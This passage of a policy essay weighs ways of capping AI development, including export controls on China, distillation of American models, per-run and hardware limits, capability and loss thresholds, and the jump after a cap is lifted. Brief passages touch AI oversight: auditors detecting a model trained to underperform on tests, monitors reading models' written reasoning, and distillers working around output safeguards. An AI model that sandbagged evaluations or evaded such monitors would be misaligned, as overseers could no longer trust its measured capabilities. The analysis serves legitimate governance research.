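These results fit the claim but are weak evidence for it. Copying someone else's software shows interest in it but doesn't show that the copier invented anything. Jin and colleagues also inferred each developer's country from the time of day, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China. If the times were in UTC, which GitHub normally uses, a programmer in New York would count as Chinese until early afternoon. Their second measure uses raw numbers of papers, so it would rise with China's total output of AI research even if researchers' priorities stayed the same. ChatGPT also appeared less than two months after the first controls and changed what researchers everywhere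 worked on. Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim to have shown a cause.

Judging by the study and DeepSeek's own papers, the controls probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers chose to work on. There is little evidence that the controls led them to discover efficient methods faster overall.

### Older, smuggled and rented chips

Some of what looks like efficiency is compute that the controls failed to stop. High-Flyer had stockpiled 10,000 A100s, the predecessor of the H100, before the controls began. The H800s that trained V3 were also legal purchases if DeepSeek bought them before October 2023.

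Smuggling probably added to this. Amodei notes that any H100s among the reported 50,000 Hopper chips must have entered China illegally, although Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the rules. According to leaked minutes described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors in 2026 that larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Huawei had nonetheless allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, which DeepSeek was buying mainly to support Chinese hardware.

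Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, sold them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives Chinese companies access to computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

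That is enough to repeat V3's training in about five months, based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported. The rule therefore makes it much harder to train a frontier model on rented chips but still allows considerable research.

Estimates of China's compute are rough because companies have good reason to hide smuggled and rented chips. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10–20% of the country's estimated computing performance.

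### Learning from the leaders

By late 2026 several Chinese companies were releasing strong models, including DeepSeek's V4, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM series and Xiaomi's MiMo. These companies could all study what American companies had achieved. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, several other developers built their own within months, sometimes with much less training compute. Epoch AI gives an older example from biology, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

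Such spillovers help a follower avoid dead ends, but Epoch AI doubts that they could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Copying takes time, and the leaders keep advancing in the meantime. American companies can also copy Chinese ones, especially those that publish their models and methods. Z.ai and MiniMax also devoted only a small share of their spending to final training runs, which suggests that they had plenty left to work out for themselves.

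Distillation more clearly helps laboratories that are behind, because the strongest models are the most useful to learn from. In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using Claude's answers. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax in February and 151 million to a campaign by Alibaba in September, much of it aimed at programming. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

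How much a model gains from distillation depends on its size. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks, and by much more on a few narrow ones, but doubts that this is enough to close a tenfold gap.

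### How far behind China is

In December 2026 ChinaTalk combined estimates of these effects. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even including what Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute attributes the 6.5-month difference between the expected and actual leads to distillation. ChinaTalk itself estimates that China is 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

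If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold saving in compute. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold.

On these figures, distillation explains the whole difference, but the estimate for distillation is too uncertain to rule out the possibility that Chinese methods are also better. If scarcity had made Chinese methods twice as efficient as American ones, the advantage would be worth only about three months on the same scale. Distillation would then have to be worth about three months instead of six, which is well within the estimate's uncertainty.

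The size of the gap is also uncertain. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk suggests adding two months to the American lead for this reason. With a longer lead, even less of the Chinese laboratories' performance would need to be explained by ingenuity.

Changes in the capability gap over time are more informative. If scarce compute made Chinese developers improve their methods faster than American developers year after year, the gap should have narrowed unless China's relative supply of compute was shrinking. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that neither the compute gap nor the capability gap had changed much. Tang Jie, chief executive of Z.ai, said the capability gap might be widening. Scarcity could still have produced a one-time gain in efficiency, but a permanently faster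 rate of discovery looks unlikely.

New safeguards against distillation may provide a better test of how much Chinese developers depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect companies that harvest their outputs. Anthropic reports early signs of a 90–99% reduction in data taken, though it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. If the reduction lasts and distillation matters as much as ChinaTalk argues, the gap should grow. If the gap stays at seven months, Chinese developers' own methods probably account for more of their progress.

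### Why a universal cap would be different

Export controls restrict who can buy which chips but do not limit the size of a training run. A Chinese company with a small cluster could still do a larger run by training for longer, and Chinese companies' largest runs kept growing. Four years of controls are therefore evidence about algorithmic progress when compute is scarce but still growing, whereas a fixed cap would stop that growth.

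The more important difference is that American companies kept training larger models. They also published some of what they learned and sold access to models that others could learn from. Under a universal cap, developers could still learn from existing models and from one another, but nobody would be training much larger models to learn from. If following the American companies saved China about half a year, its rate of progress since 2022 overstates what a whole industry could achieve under the same limit.

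ChinaTalk argues similarly that if only American companies accepted limits on their compute, they would lose less of their lead than many people expect. By the Institute for Progress's figures, halving their compute would delay them by about three months. Chinese companies would also have fewer new American advances to copy.

Algorithmic progress could be faster under a universal cap than under the export controls, which affected only part of the field. Epoch AI thinks the best-paid and probably strongest researchers work at companies with abundant chips, and a universal cap would give those companies a much stronger reason to look for methods that save compute. If the cap applied only to individual training runs, they could also test their ideas on far more chips than DeepSeek had. Liang told investors that the gap with American companies lay mainly in high-quality labelled data, where the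 bottleneck was time, not money or chips.

Reasoning models show why China's experience is hard to apply to a universal cap. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1 took about ten times as much compute to train as the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek's R1. R1 shows that the method works at the smaller scale, so a universal cap of 10^25 FLOP would not have ruled out reasoning models. But DeepSeek released R1 after OpenAI had shown what such models could do. Nobody knows how much longer the discovery would have taken if every developer had been limited to DeepSeek's scale.

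## What different kinds of cap leave open

Developers find better algorithms using human researchers, AI systems that help them, compute for experiments, training data and lessons from earlier large models. Each kind of cap restricts some of these inputs, and developers will rely more on the others.

### A limit on each training run

Under a per-run limit, a developer can still hire more researchers, run more copies of its existing models to assist them, add experiments below the limit and let its models reason for longer when they answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that AI would become more capable through bigger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to longer reasoning. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats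 restricting training, post-training and the use of models as separate powers that a government may need. Rules about training do little to contain a dangerous model that already exists.

Anthropic delayed one large training run, moving the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted time to strengthen its security and bring the model's behaviour closer to human values and intentions. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies need to slow down.

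The delay left most inputs to research unrestricted. Smaller-scale research could continue, and Amodei expected it to make up for part of the delay. If methods improve threefold a year, six weeks of research raises training efficiency by about 13%. The January run would then produce a slightly better model than the November run would have, but later. UA.News reports that Anthropic did reduce the labour devoted to improving capabilities, moving dozens of engineers to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

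Outsiders can't easily check any of this. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. TechTrenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company's October prospectus already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A legal limit on training runs would need better evidence than dates that companies set and report themselves.

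### Lowering the limit over time

Legislators might lower the limit on a schedule to hold effective compute constant, but they would have to guess the rate of algorithmic progress in advance. Suppose they divide the limit by 1.5 each year, but efficiency triples annually. After four years, the effective compute of the largest permitted run will have grown 16-fold. If they instead divide the limit by three each year and efficiency rises only 1.5-fold, effective compute will have shrunk to a sixteenth, and developers might be barred from training models as good as the ones they already sell. Both rates of efficiency growth are within the range of published estimates.

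*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes lowering the limit only when someone matches a set performance with less compute. This avoids the need for a forecast, but it ties the limit to catch-up progress, which includes distillation. The limit could therefore fall much faster than is needed to hold back the most capable models.

Any exemption for small clusters has to shrink too. Scher and colleagues' treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Once efficiency has risen 16-fold, one H100 can do what 16 could when the treaty began. That takes about two and a half years if efficiency triples each year, and almost seven if it rises 1.5-fold. To hold the exemption at its original effective compute after that, inspectors would have to track single chips.

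### A limit on the compute used for research

A limit on research compute restricts experiments that a per-run limit would allow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that the US government regulate how AI companies divide their compute. Companies would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. At most 5% would remain for making models more capable, including training, experiments and AI systems that assist researchers.

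The publication rule exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much research is both. A company that used its safety compute to find a more efficient training method would fund the work alone and then have to share the result with its competitors. The rule therefore weakens the motive for such work, but any method the work still produces spreads to the whole industry. Too much openness could also make the safety research less useful, because companies would avoid testing their latest secret methods. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

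For its forecasts, the group assumes that the published safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so about a tenth of a company's compute in effect goes to making models more capable. It also assumes that the rules begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. In its model, most of the extra time the policy gains comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group considers this a drawback because it thinks a slowdown is more useful later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety research.

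The production function used earlier for frozen experiments gives a rough idea of the effect on algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, so a limit of one tenth would be a fivefold cut. Suppose experiment compute had been growing threefold a year and λ and β are both 1. Over four years, efficiency would rise 81-fold without the cut, 17-fold with it, and 5.4-fold if experiment compute were frozen at its original level. The cut slows progress more than the freeze at first but less over four years, because a percentage limit lets research compute grow with the company. At threefold growth a year, research compute returns to its old level after about 18 months. Serving customers also brings in money to buy more chips.

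The strictest version would require companies to use all their compute for outside customers, which amounts to a pause on training. The AI Futures Project concedes that people would still find ways to run models more efficiently. These gains would not make any model more capable during the pause, but once training resumed, they would reduce the compute needed to generate attempts for reinforcement learning and to run AI researchers. Companies might also generate large amounts of training data just before the pause and keep it for later.

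A company could try to get around a partial limit through its customers. An outside firm might use the company's models to generate training examples and sell them back, and the compute would count as serving customers. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that the compute reported as serving customers was used for that purpose.

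Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the promise but says the companies have not fully kept it, partly to protect their intellectual property. An auditor of compute shares would run into the same problem, because companies are most secretive about the workloads that most need checking.

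### Keeping the newest models out of research

The AI Futures Project also suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. This rule would limit only how capable researchers' AI assistants are, without restricting human researchers, experiments or large training runs.

Amodei wants a legal waiting period of about 60–90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a voluntary period of 14 days. These rules differ greatly in strength. METR found that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a nine-month-old model can manage tasks about a quarter as long as the newest model can. A model 60–90 days old can manage tasks between about 60% and 75% as long, and a 14-day-old model can manage tasks 93% as long.

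How much such a rule slows algorithmic progress depends on how much AI systems contribute to research. WPXI reports that METR researchers, who reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If each model helps more than the last, a waiting period interrupts the feedback. If AI's help matters little, the rule barely slows progress but also burdens companies little. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that people who doubt that runaway AI research is possible may find the rule easier to accept. In the group's model, progress under the rule is faster than under the minimum shares when AI capability is low and slower when it is high.

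Auditors would have to decide what counts as assisting AI research. A model that repairs a company's data-processing software may speed up the company's experiments even if no one thinks of the work as research. Anthropic exempts safety, alignment and security work from its 14-day period, and TechTrenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as such work. The AI Futures Project would prefer exceptions for safety research and testing but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

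### A limit on training hardware

A hardware limit restricts both large training runs and experiments, and inspectors don't need to know what either is for. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, all at Berkeley, proposed a version they call a hardwired pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but restrict the operations that training needs. As these became available, governments would phase out the older chips.

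Some of the new chips could have an approved model's design and parameters built into their circuits. Holliday told Nautilus that even an AI system could not use inference-only chips to train its successor. It could still use them to write code and propose new methods, but testing most of those methods would require chips that can train. Reinforcement learning would also require such chips for its parameter updates, though a cheating developer might generate the attempts on inference-only chips and save its few training chips for the updates. A chip with fixed parameters would prevent this after the first round, because it could not run the updated model.

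The proposal relies on the small number of companies that supply chipmakers. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and it depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Governments would also need a census of existing chips. Fithian argues that they could find most of these chips through sales records and tax filings, since businesses want to deduct the cost of such expensive equipment.

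Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen write in Mint that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They give no rate, though it matters a great deal. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The table shows how many chips of the same kind a secret project would need to match Astra in the same time. The third column uses 10,000 chips, the number Koopmanschap and Barten estimate satellites can reliably detect.

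| Gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after ten years | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 1,700 | 5.7 |
| 2-fold a year | 98 | 3.3 |
| 3-fold a year | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3-fold a year at first, then slowing as if experiment compute were frozen (β = 1) | 8,300 | 8.2 |

If efficiency kept tripling, a handful of chips could reproduce today's leading model by the end of a decade-long pause. A pause could therefore plausibly last a decade only if it also slowed algorithmic research considerably. It probably would, because researchers would lose most of the chips they use for experiments. But many past innovations needed no more than eight H100s, and a few thousand unregistered chips would support many small experiments. A pause might also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where people could use training-capable chips for declared research.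 Methods discovered there could help someone cheating elsewhere.

Matching Astra may be the wrong standard, because the pause is meant to stop models from going far beyond it. If the level that governments fear needs ten times Astra's effective compute, the chip numbers in the table rise tenfold. If training efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, it would take almost six more years to reach each number, but at threefold a year only about two. The three authors acknowledge that cheating could become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient. To deter cheating, they rely on monitoring and on each country's fear of losing the agreement.

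A pause that lets chip production continue leaves less time to respond to a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, but total compute keeps growing. A country that secretly broke the agreement could therefore advance faster each year, even if both countries' best models stayed the same, and its rival would have less time to respond.

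Better algorithms shorten that time further. Suppose a secret project would take a year if it started when the pause began. If the hardware it can divert doubles and algorithmic efficiency rises 1.5-fold each year, the same project would take four months if it started a year later and about six weeks if it started the year after that. Stopping the production of training chips would end the growth in hardware but not in efficiency.

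### A limit on measured capability

A capability limit automatically accounts for better algorithms, because it applies to what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. In the essay that included OpenAI's loss figures, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not pass the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

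Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, compared with 0.76 for the model that solved open problems in mathematics. A limit just above that range would be an obvious choice, but Business Standard notes that he did not specify an initial figure or a starting date.

A limit on loss has one practical advantage. Loss falls gradually during pretraining, so an auditor could check it during the run and tell the developer to stop at the limit. A more efficient method produces a better base model under a FLOP limit, but under a loss limit it produces the same base model with less compute. If efficiency tripled each year, after four years a developer could reach the limit with 1/81 of the compute. Many more companies could then reach it, and the richest could use the compute they saved for reinforcement learning.

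That gap is large because, as Pachocki concedes, pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reasoning. He also writes that algorithmic progress can blur the line between the stages of training. A developer might exploit this by pretraining on less code, which would keep the model's loss on code high, and then teaching it to program. His proposal would need measurements besides loss, which it allows for.

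Pachocki lists three other weaknesses. Developers train and test on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, so a regulator could not tell from loss alone whether a model was dangerous. Finally, the floor on loss is unknown.

A government that doesn't know the floor can't tell how much more effective compute it would permit by moving from one limit to the next, which makes the distance between limits hard to choose. Suppose loss above the floor follows the power law introduced earlier, with an α of 0.10. Lowering loss from 0.76 to 0.70 then takes about 14 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.50, and about 110 times as much if it is 0.60.

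Still, a loss limit would address gains in compute efficiency, which FLOP limits ignore. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it "directionally much better than just compute", because more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the acceleration in AI research.

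Tests of finished models would also measure gains from reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private benchmarks that companies cannot train for. Auditors would also need to test models that a company uses only internally. A company might train a model to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on the same kind of task and by having AI systems review the company's research. Even when the scores are accurate, a company learns them only after training the model. Better prompting or a better way of connecting the model to tools may then raise its capability above the limit with no new training.

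Amodei prefers capability limits to limits on research compute. He wants a regulator to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also propose a series of capability levels, and a company would have to show evidence of adequate protection before moving up. But according to UA.News, they don't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

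The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term design would limit estimated risk. Independent assessors might, for example, require a company to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. This is the only design here that gives companies a reason to agree on less efficient algorithms. The group imagines them adopting a safer method even though it needs ten times as much compute. But nobody can measure a risk of 1% a month, so the limit would be only as reliable as the assessors' judgement. A hostile government could also use those judgements to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a limit on compute.

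### A limit on research itself

The remaining option is to restrict the search for better algorithms directly. *The Closing Window* outlines a regime, based on Scher and colleagues' treaty, in which authorities would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. The regime would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research on distributed training, which lets people train one model on chips in many places. Distributed training could defeat the monitoring even if it saved no compute, because a developer could spread a prohibited run across many small, unregistered sites.

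Restrictions on research, if they work, make every other limit last longer. In the table for the hardwired pause, reducing the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold lengthens the time until 10,000 chips can match Astra from about two years to almost six.

Restrictions on research are also the hardest to enforce. The NanoGPT speedrun contestants found useful methods with eight H100s, half as many as the treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. Inspectors therefore couldn't detect such small experiments by counting chips. They would have to watch what researchers work on, which could mean reading their code or monitoring their use of AI. A new optimiser may be useful in both weather forecasting and language models, so the authorities would also have to decide when work in other fields was forbidden. A state could continue the research in secret with a small team. It would lose the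 benefit of other people's published research, but it would have almost no competitors.

*The Closing Window* proposes letting people keep using existing models, on the ground that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If much more dangerous models already existed, the regime would also have to monitor how people used them, including for AI research, or restrict chips to running approved models. That would extend monitoring to clusters too small to train a frontier model but large enough to run one.

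Governments could also require publication instead of banning research. For an international agreement, the AI Futures Project recommends making all AI research public. Companies would then gain less from finding a better algorithm, and inspectors could compare what they found in data centres with published research. But everyone would learn of each new method, including people preparing to break the agreement. The group is more cautious about the United States doing this alone, partly because it would give American methods to Chinese companies. For domestic rules, it would require publication only of safety research.

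### Costs of measurement and enforcement

| Design | Inputs to algorithmic progress that it leaves free | What authorities must measure | Main cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit per training run | Researchers, AI assistance, smaller experiments and longer reasoning | FLOP used in each large run | Low at first, but smaller clusters become dangerous as methods improve |
| Falling limit per run | The same, except that the permitted experiments shrink | FLOP and the rate of algorithmic progress | Monitoring ever smaller clusters, and prohibiting runs that used to be legal |
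| Minimum shares for customers and published safety research | Researchers, growth in total compute and more efficient use of models | The purpose of every large workload | Auditors with access to company secrets |
| Nine-month rule for AI assistants | Researchers, experiments and large training runs | Which AI activity assists research | Reviewing how companies use AI internally |
| Hardwired pause | Researchers, approved models, hidden chips and any scientific preserves | The number, location and use of training-capable chips | A worldwide chip census, control of factories and new chip designs |
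| Limit on pretraining loss | All inputs, with gains going into cheaper base models and post-training | Loss on a shared, private set of text | Access to unreleased base models and agreement on a test |
| Limit on tested capability | All inputs, until a model reaches the limit | Performance of internal models with their tools | Repeated testing and detecting deliberate underperformance |
| Restrictions on research | Existing methods, secret work and research in neighbouring fields | What researchers and their AI systems are working on | Intrusive monitoring and the loss of some harmless research |

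## What happens when a cap is lifted

According to AI Impacts, a cap could end suddenly if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or the government repeals it, perhaps after a rival country makes a startling advance. Developers might also find a way to evade the cap. If none of this happens, the overhang is harmless because nobody can use the stored compute.

If the cap ends, the main question is how far developers catch up with the path they would otherwise have followed. They can jump back to that path only if compute is most of what they lack. AI Impacts suggests two thought experiments for judging this. The first is to ask how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had used the same amount of compute in 2018. The second is to ask whether a laboratory could go straight to a run of 10^28 FLOP without wasting much of the extra compute.

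### The size of the jump

Suppose a government limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP for four years. Without the cap, the largest runs would have grown fourfold a year, a 256-fold increase to 2.56 × 10^28 FLOP. If training efficiency also tripled each year, it would have risen 81-fold, and effective compute about 20,700-fold. The table compares this uncapped path with four restrictions. The 5.4-fold gain is the earlier estimate for four years of frozen experiments.

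| Restriction during the four years | Gain in efficiency | Increase in the largest run when the restriction ends | Total rise in effective compute | Time behind the uncapped path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81× | – | 20,700× | – |
| Limit on each run, with chip building as before | 81× | 256× | 20,700× | None |
| Limit on all training and experiments, with chip building as before | 5.4× | 256× | 1,400× | 13 months |
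| The same limit, but chip supply only doubles each year | 5.4× | 16× | 86× | 26 months |
| Limit on hardware, with no new chips | 5.4× | None | 5.4× | 40 months |

Lifting a per-run limit produces a steep jump to the level developers would have reached without it. None of these restrictions leaves developers ahead of that level.

Developers whose experiments had been frozen would start with algorithms one-fifteenth as efficient as they would have been without the cap, but they could then use the stored chips for experiments too. If experiment compute returned at once to a path on which it triples each year, and λ and β in the production function are both 1, efficiency would reach 46% of its uncapped level after six months, 69% after a year and 90% after two.

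The 256-fold jump depends on companies continuing to buy chips even though they can't use them for larger runs. Performance per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so after four years a fixed budget would buy about 2.9 times as much compute. The remaining factor of about 90 would have to come from larger budgets.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that a pause would hurt those budgets by reducing investment in chip design, factories, data centres and research, and by leading fewer people to enter the field. Many of these inputs depend on earlier ones, so developers could not make up all the delays at once. Commenters replied that Nvidia also sells chips for video games and that demand for running existing models would keep growing. That reply is convincing for a cap on training, which leaves companies free to serve customers, but much less so for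 a halt to all AI development.

One commenter estimated that after a three-year pause the largest run would be about 32,000 times larger, with 64-fold from chips, 64-fold from algorithms and 8-fold from spending. This is too high for the increase that would occur when the pause ends. The chip figure extrapolates from one generation of gaming cards, whereas the trend of 1.3-fold a year gives only 2.2-fold in three years. The commenter also expected algorithmic research to continue during the pause, so developers would already have been using much of the gain from algorithms.

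### Methods that developers could not use

Better methods add to the jump only if the cap kept developers from using them, for example through a direct ban. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, companies would publish new algorithms and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a country breaking the agreement could adopt all the banned methods almost instantly.

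Scale can have a similar effect without a ban. If a method's gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a twofold gain at 10^26 FLOP becomes about an elevenfold gain at 2.56 × 10^28 FLOP.

Slow algorithmic progress under a cap therefore doesn't guarantee a small jump when the cap is lifted. Suppose efficiency rises only fivefold in four years at a fixed scale, compared with 81-fold on the uncapped path. If the missing factor of 16 comes from existing methods that work better in larger models, developers recover it as soon as they train a larger model. Effective compute then jumps 256 × 16, or about 4,100-fold, back to the uncapped level. If the missing factor comes from experiments they couldn't run under the cap, they still have to run them after it ends.

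Some methods chosen under the cap, such as strict filtering of training data, might perform worse than expected in the first large runs, and developers would need time to learn which to keep.

### How long the catch-up would take

A run of 2.56 × 10^28 FLOP would occupy 2.56 million H100s running at full speed for 116 days. Even if those chips already existed, a developer would have to take them away from customers and connect them. It would also have missed the intermediate runs in which uncapped competitors would have found and fixed problems. For example, Muon's runaway attention scores became a serious problem only in larger runs.

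A careful developer might therefore raise its largest run in fourfold steps. If each step took four months instead of a year, it would catch up with the uncapped path in two years, even though that path would still be rising. If efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute would grow 192-fold a year during the catch-up, compared with 12-fold normally. That is about twice the normal speed on a logarithmic scale.

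*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a partial catch-up, assuming that compute quadruples every year and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The modeled period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and takes 18 months at full speed. By Gan's equations, a developer that paused for a year at the start of this period and then resumed with the chips added during the pause would complete it in about 11 months. It would finish about five months late, although its first advances after the pause would come a year late.

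### Could developers end up ahead?

Once a cap is lifted, developers could end up further ahead than they would have been without it, if the cap led them to methods they would otherwise have missed. Some people think this is likely because laboratories now look for improvements that will help their next, larger run, whereas under a cap they would look for ways to save compute at a fixed scale, and those methods might also work at larger scales.

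AI Impacts doubts that laboratories have neglected such opportunities, and China's experience provides little evidence of faster discovery under scarcity. But a single success could matter, because when effective compute grows 12-fold a year, an extra twofold gain puts developers about three months ahead. If that gain rose to elevenfold in the larger runs, they would be almost a year ahead. Developers would surpass where they would have been without a cap only if these discoveries were worth more than the ones researchers missed because they lacked large runs or were working on something else.

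A per-run limit might also free up compute for experiments. If a developer moves a tenth of its research and development compute from final runs to experiments, and λ and β are 1, efficiency rises 90-fold in four years instead of 81-fold. That puts the developer about two weeks ahead. A developer that had spent half its compute on final runs could double its experiments and finish about three months ahead. In both cases, the developer would have to keep expanding its experiments under the cap as fast as it did before.

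### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked through several hundred graphs for cases where progress stopped for an outside reason and then rapidly caught up, but found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once people put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

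Optical cable capacity looks more like the expected pattern, with a pause and then a full return to trend. But the pause had a technical cause, because engineers needed three changes to work together before they could introduce the next generation.

Restrictions also tend to have effects that outlast them. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments that combined DNA from different sources, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Advocates of nuclear power predict that looser regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level, but they do not expect costs to fall to where they would be now if the 1960s trend had continued. According to the study, a ban can also drive away investors and talent, and trained people may return more slowly than money.

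A LessWrong commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* suggested the Washington Naval Treaty as an example of overhang. The treaty restricted warships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving. By the commenter's count, the US carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, counting each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a large one. The study's author looked into the example and found the tonnage data too unreliable to use. Another commenter pointed out that the United States would have built many ships for a war with Japan with or without a treaty.

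The lack of examples is only weak evidence that AI would not jump. As the reader who suggested the treaty noted, pauses of this kind are very rare, so there are few cases where a jump could have followed. The land speed record also shows why the type of restriction matters. Jet engines improved because people wanted them for aircraft, and AI chips could keep improving under a training cap because companies want them to run existing models.

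### Is a fast catch-up worse than steady growth?

The argument for steady growth is that time matters most just before models become very dangerous, because safety researchers then have more relevant systems to study and governments better understand what they face. *AI pause will likely backfire* claims that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing close to a general intelligence to experiment on, and that much of their work led nowhere. If that is right, researchers would learn less from four years with models frozen at the cap than from four years with steadily better ones.

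In the example of fourfold steps described above, effective compute would take about six months to rise from about 1,700 to 20,700 times its starting level during the catch-up, compared with a year without a cap. But the developer would reach the lower level 19 months later than without the cap, and the higher level 13 months later. Researchers would have half as long to study models in this range but over a year longer to prepare for them.

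*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful. The example supports the weaker claim. Showing that a pause is harmful requires arguing that the months lost near the end are worth more than the extra time gained before them. The post adds that if the final stretch is expected to take only a year or two anyway, a pause can shorten it by much only if developers use up the overhang within months.

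*Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that building AI systems as early as possible helps solve alignment. It adds that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is a good reason to doubt his motives, but the overhang argument does not depend on them.

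Gan calculates how a pause would affect the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieved nothing. The calculation includes one danger that grows with each month people use a capable model and another that comes with each advance to a stronger one. A year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, from an assumed 75%, because the developer later spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability. The calculation assumes that a given advance is no more dangerous when it happens faster, which people worried about overhangs dispute.

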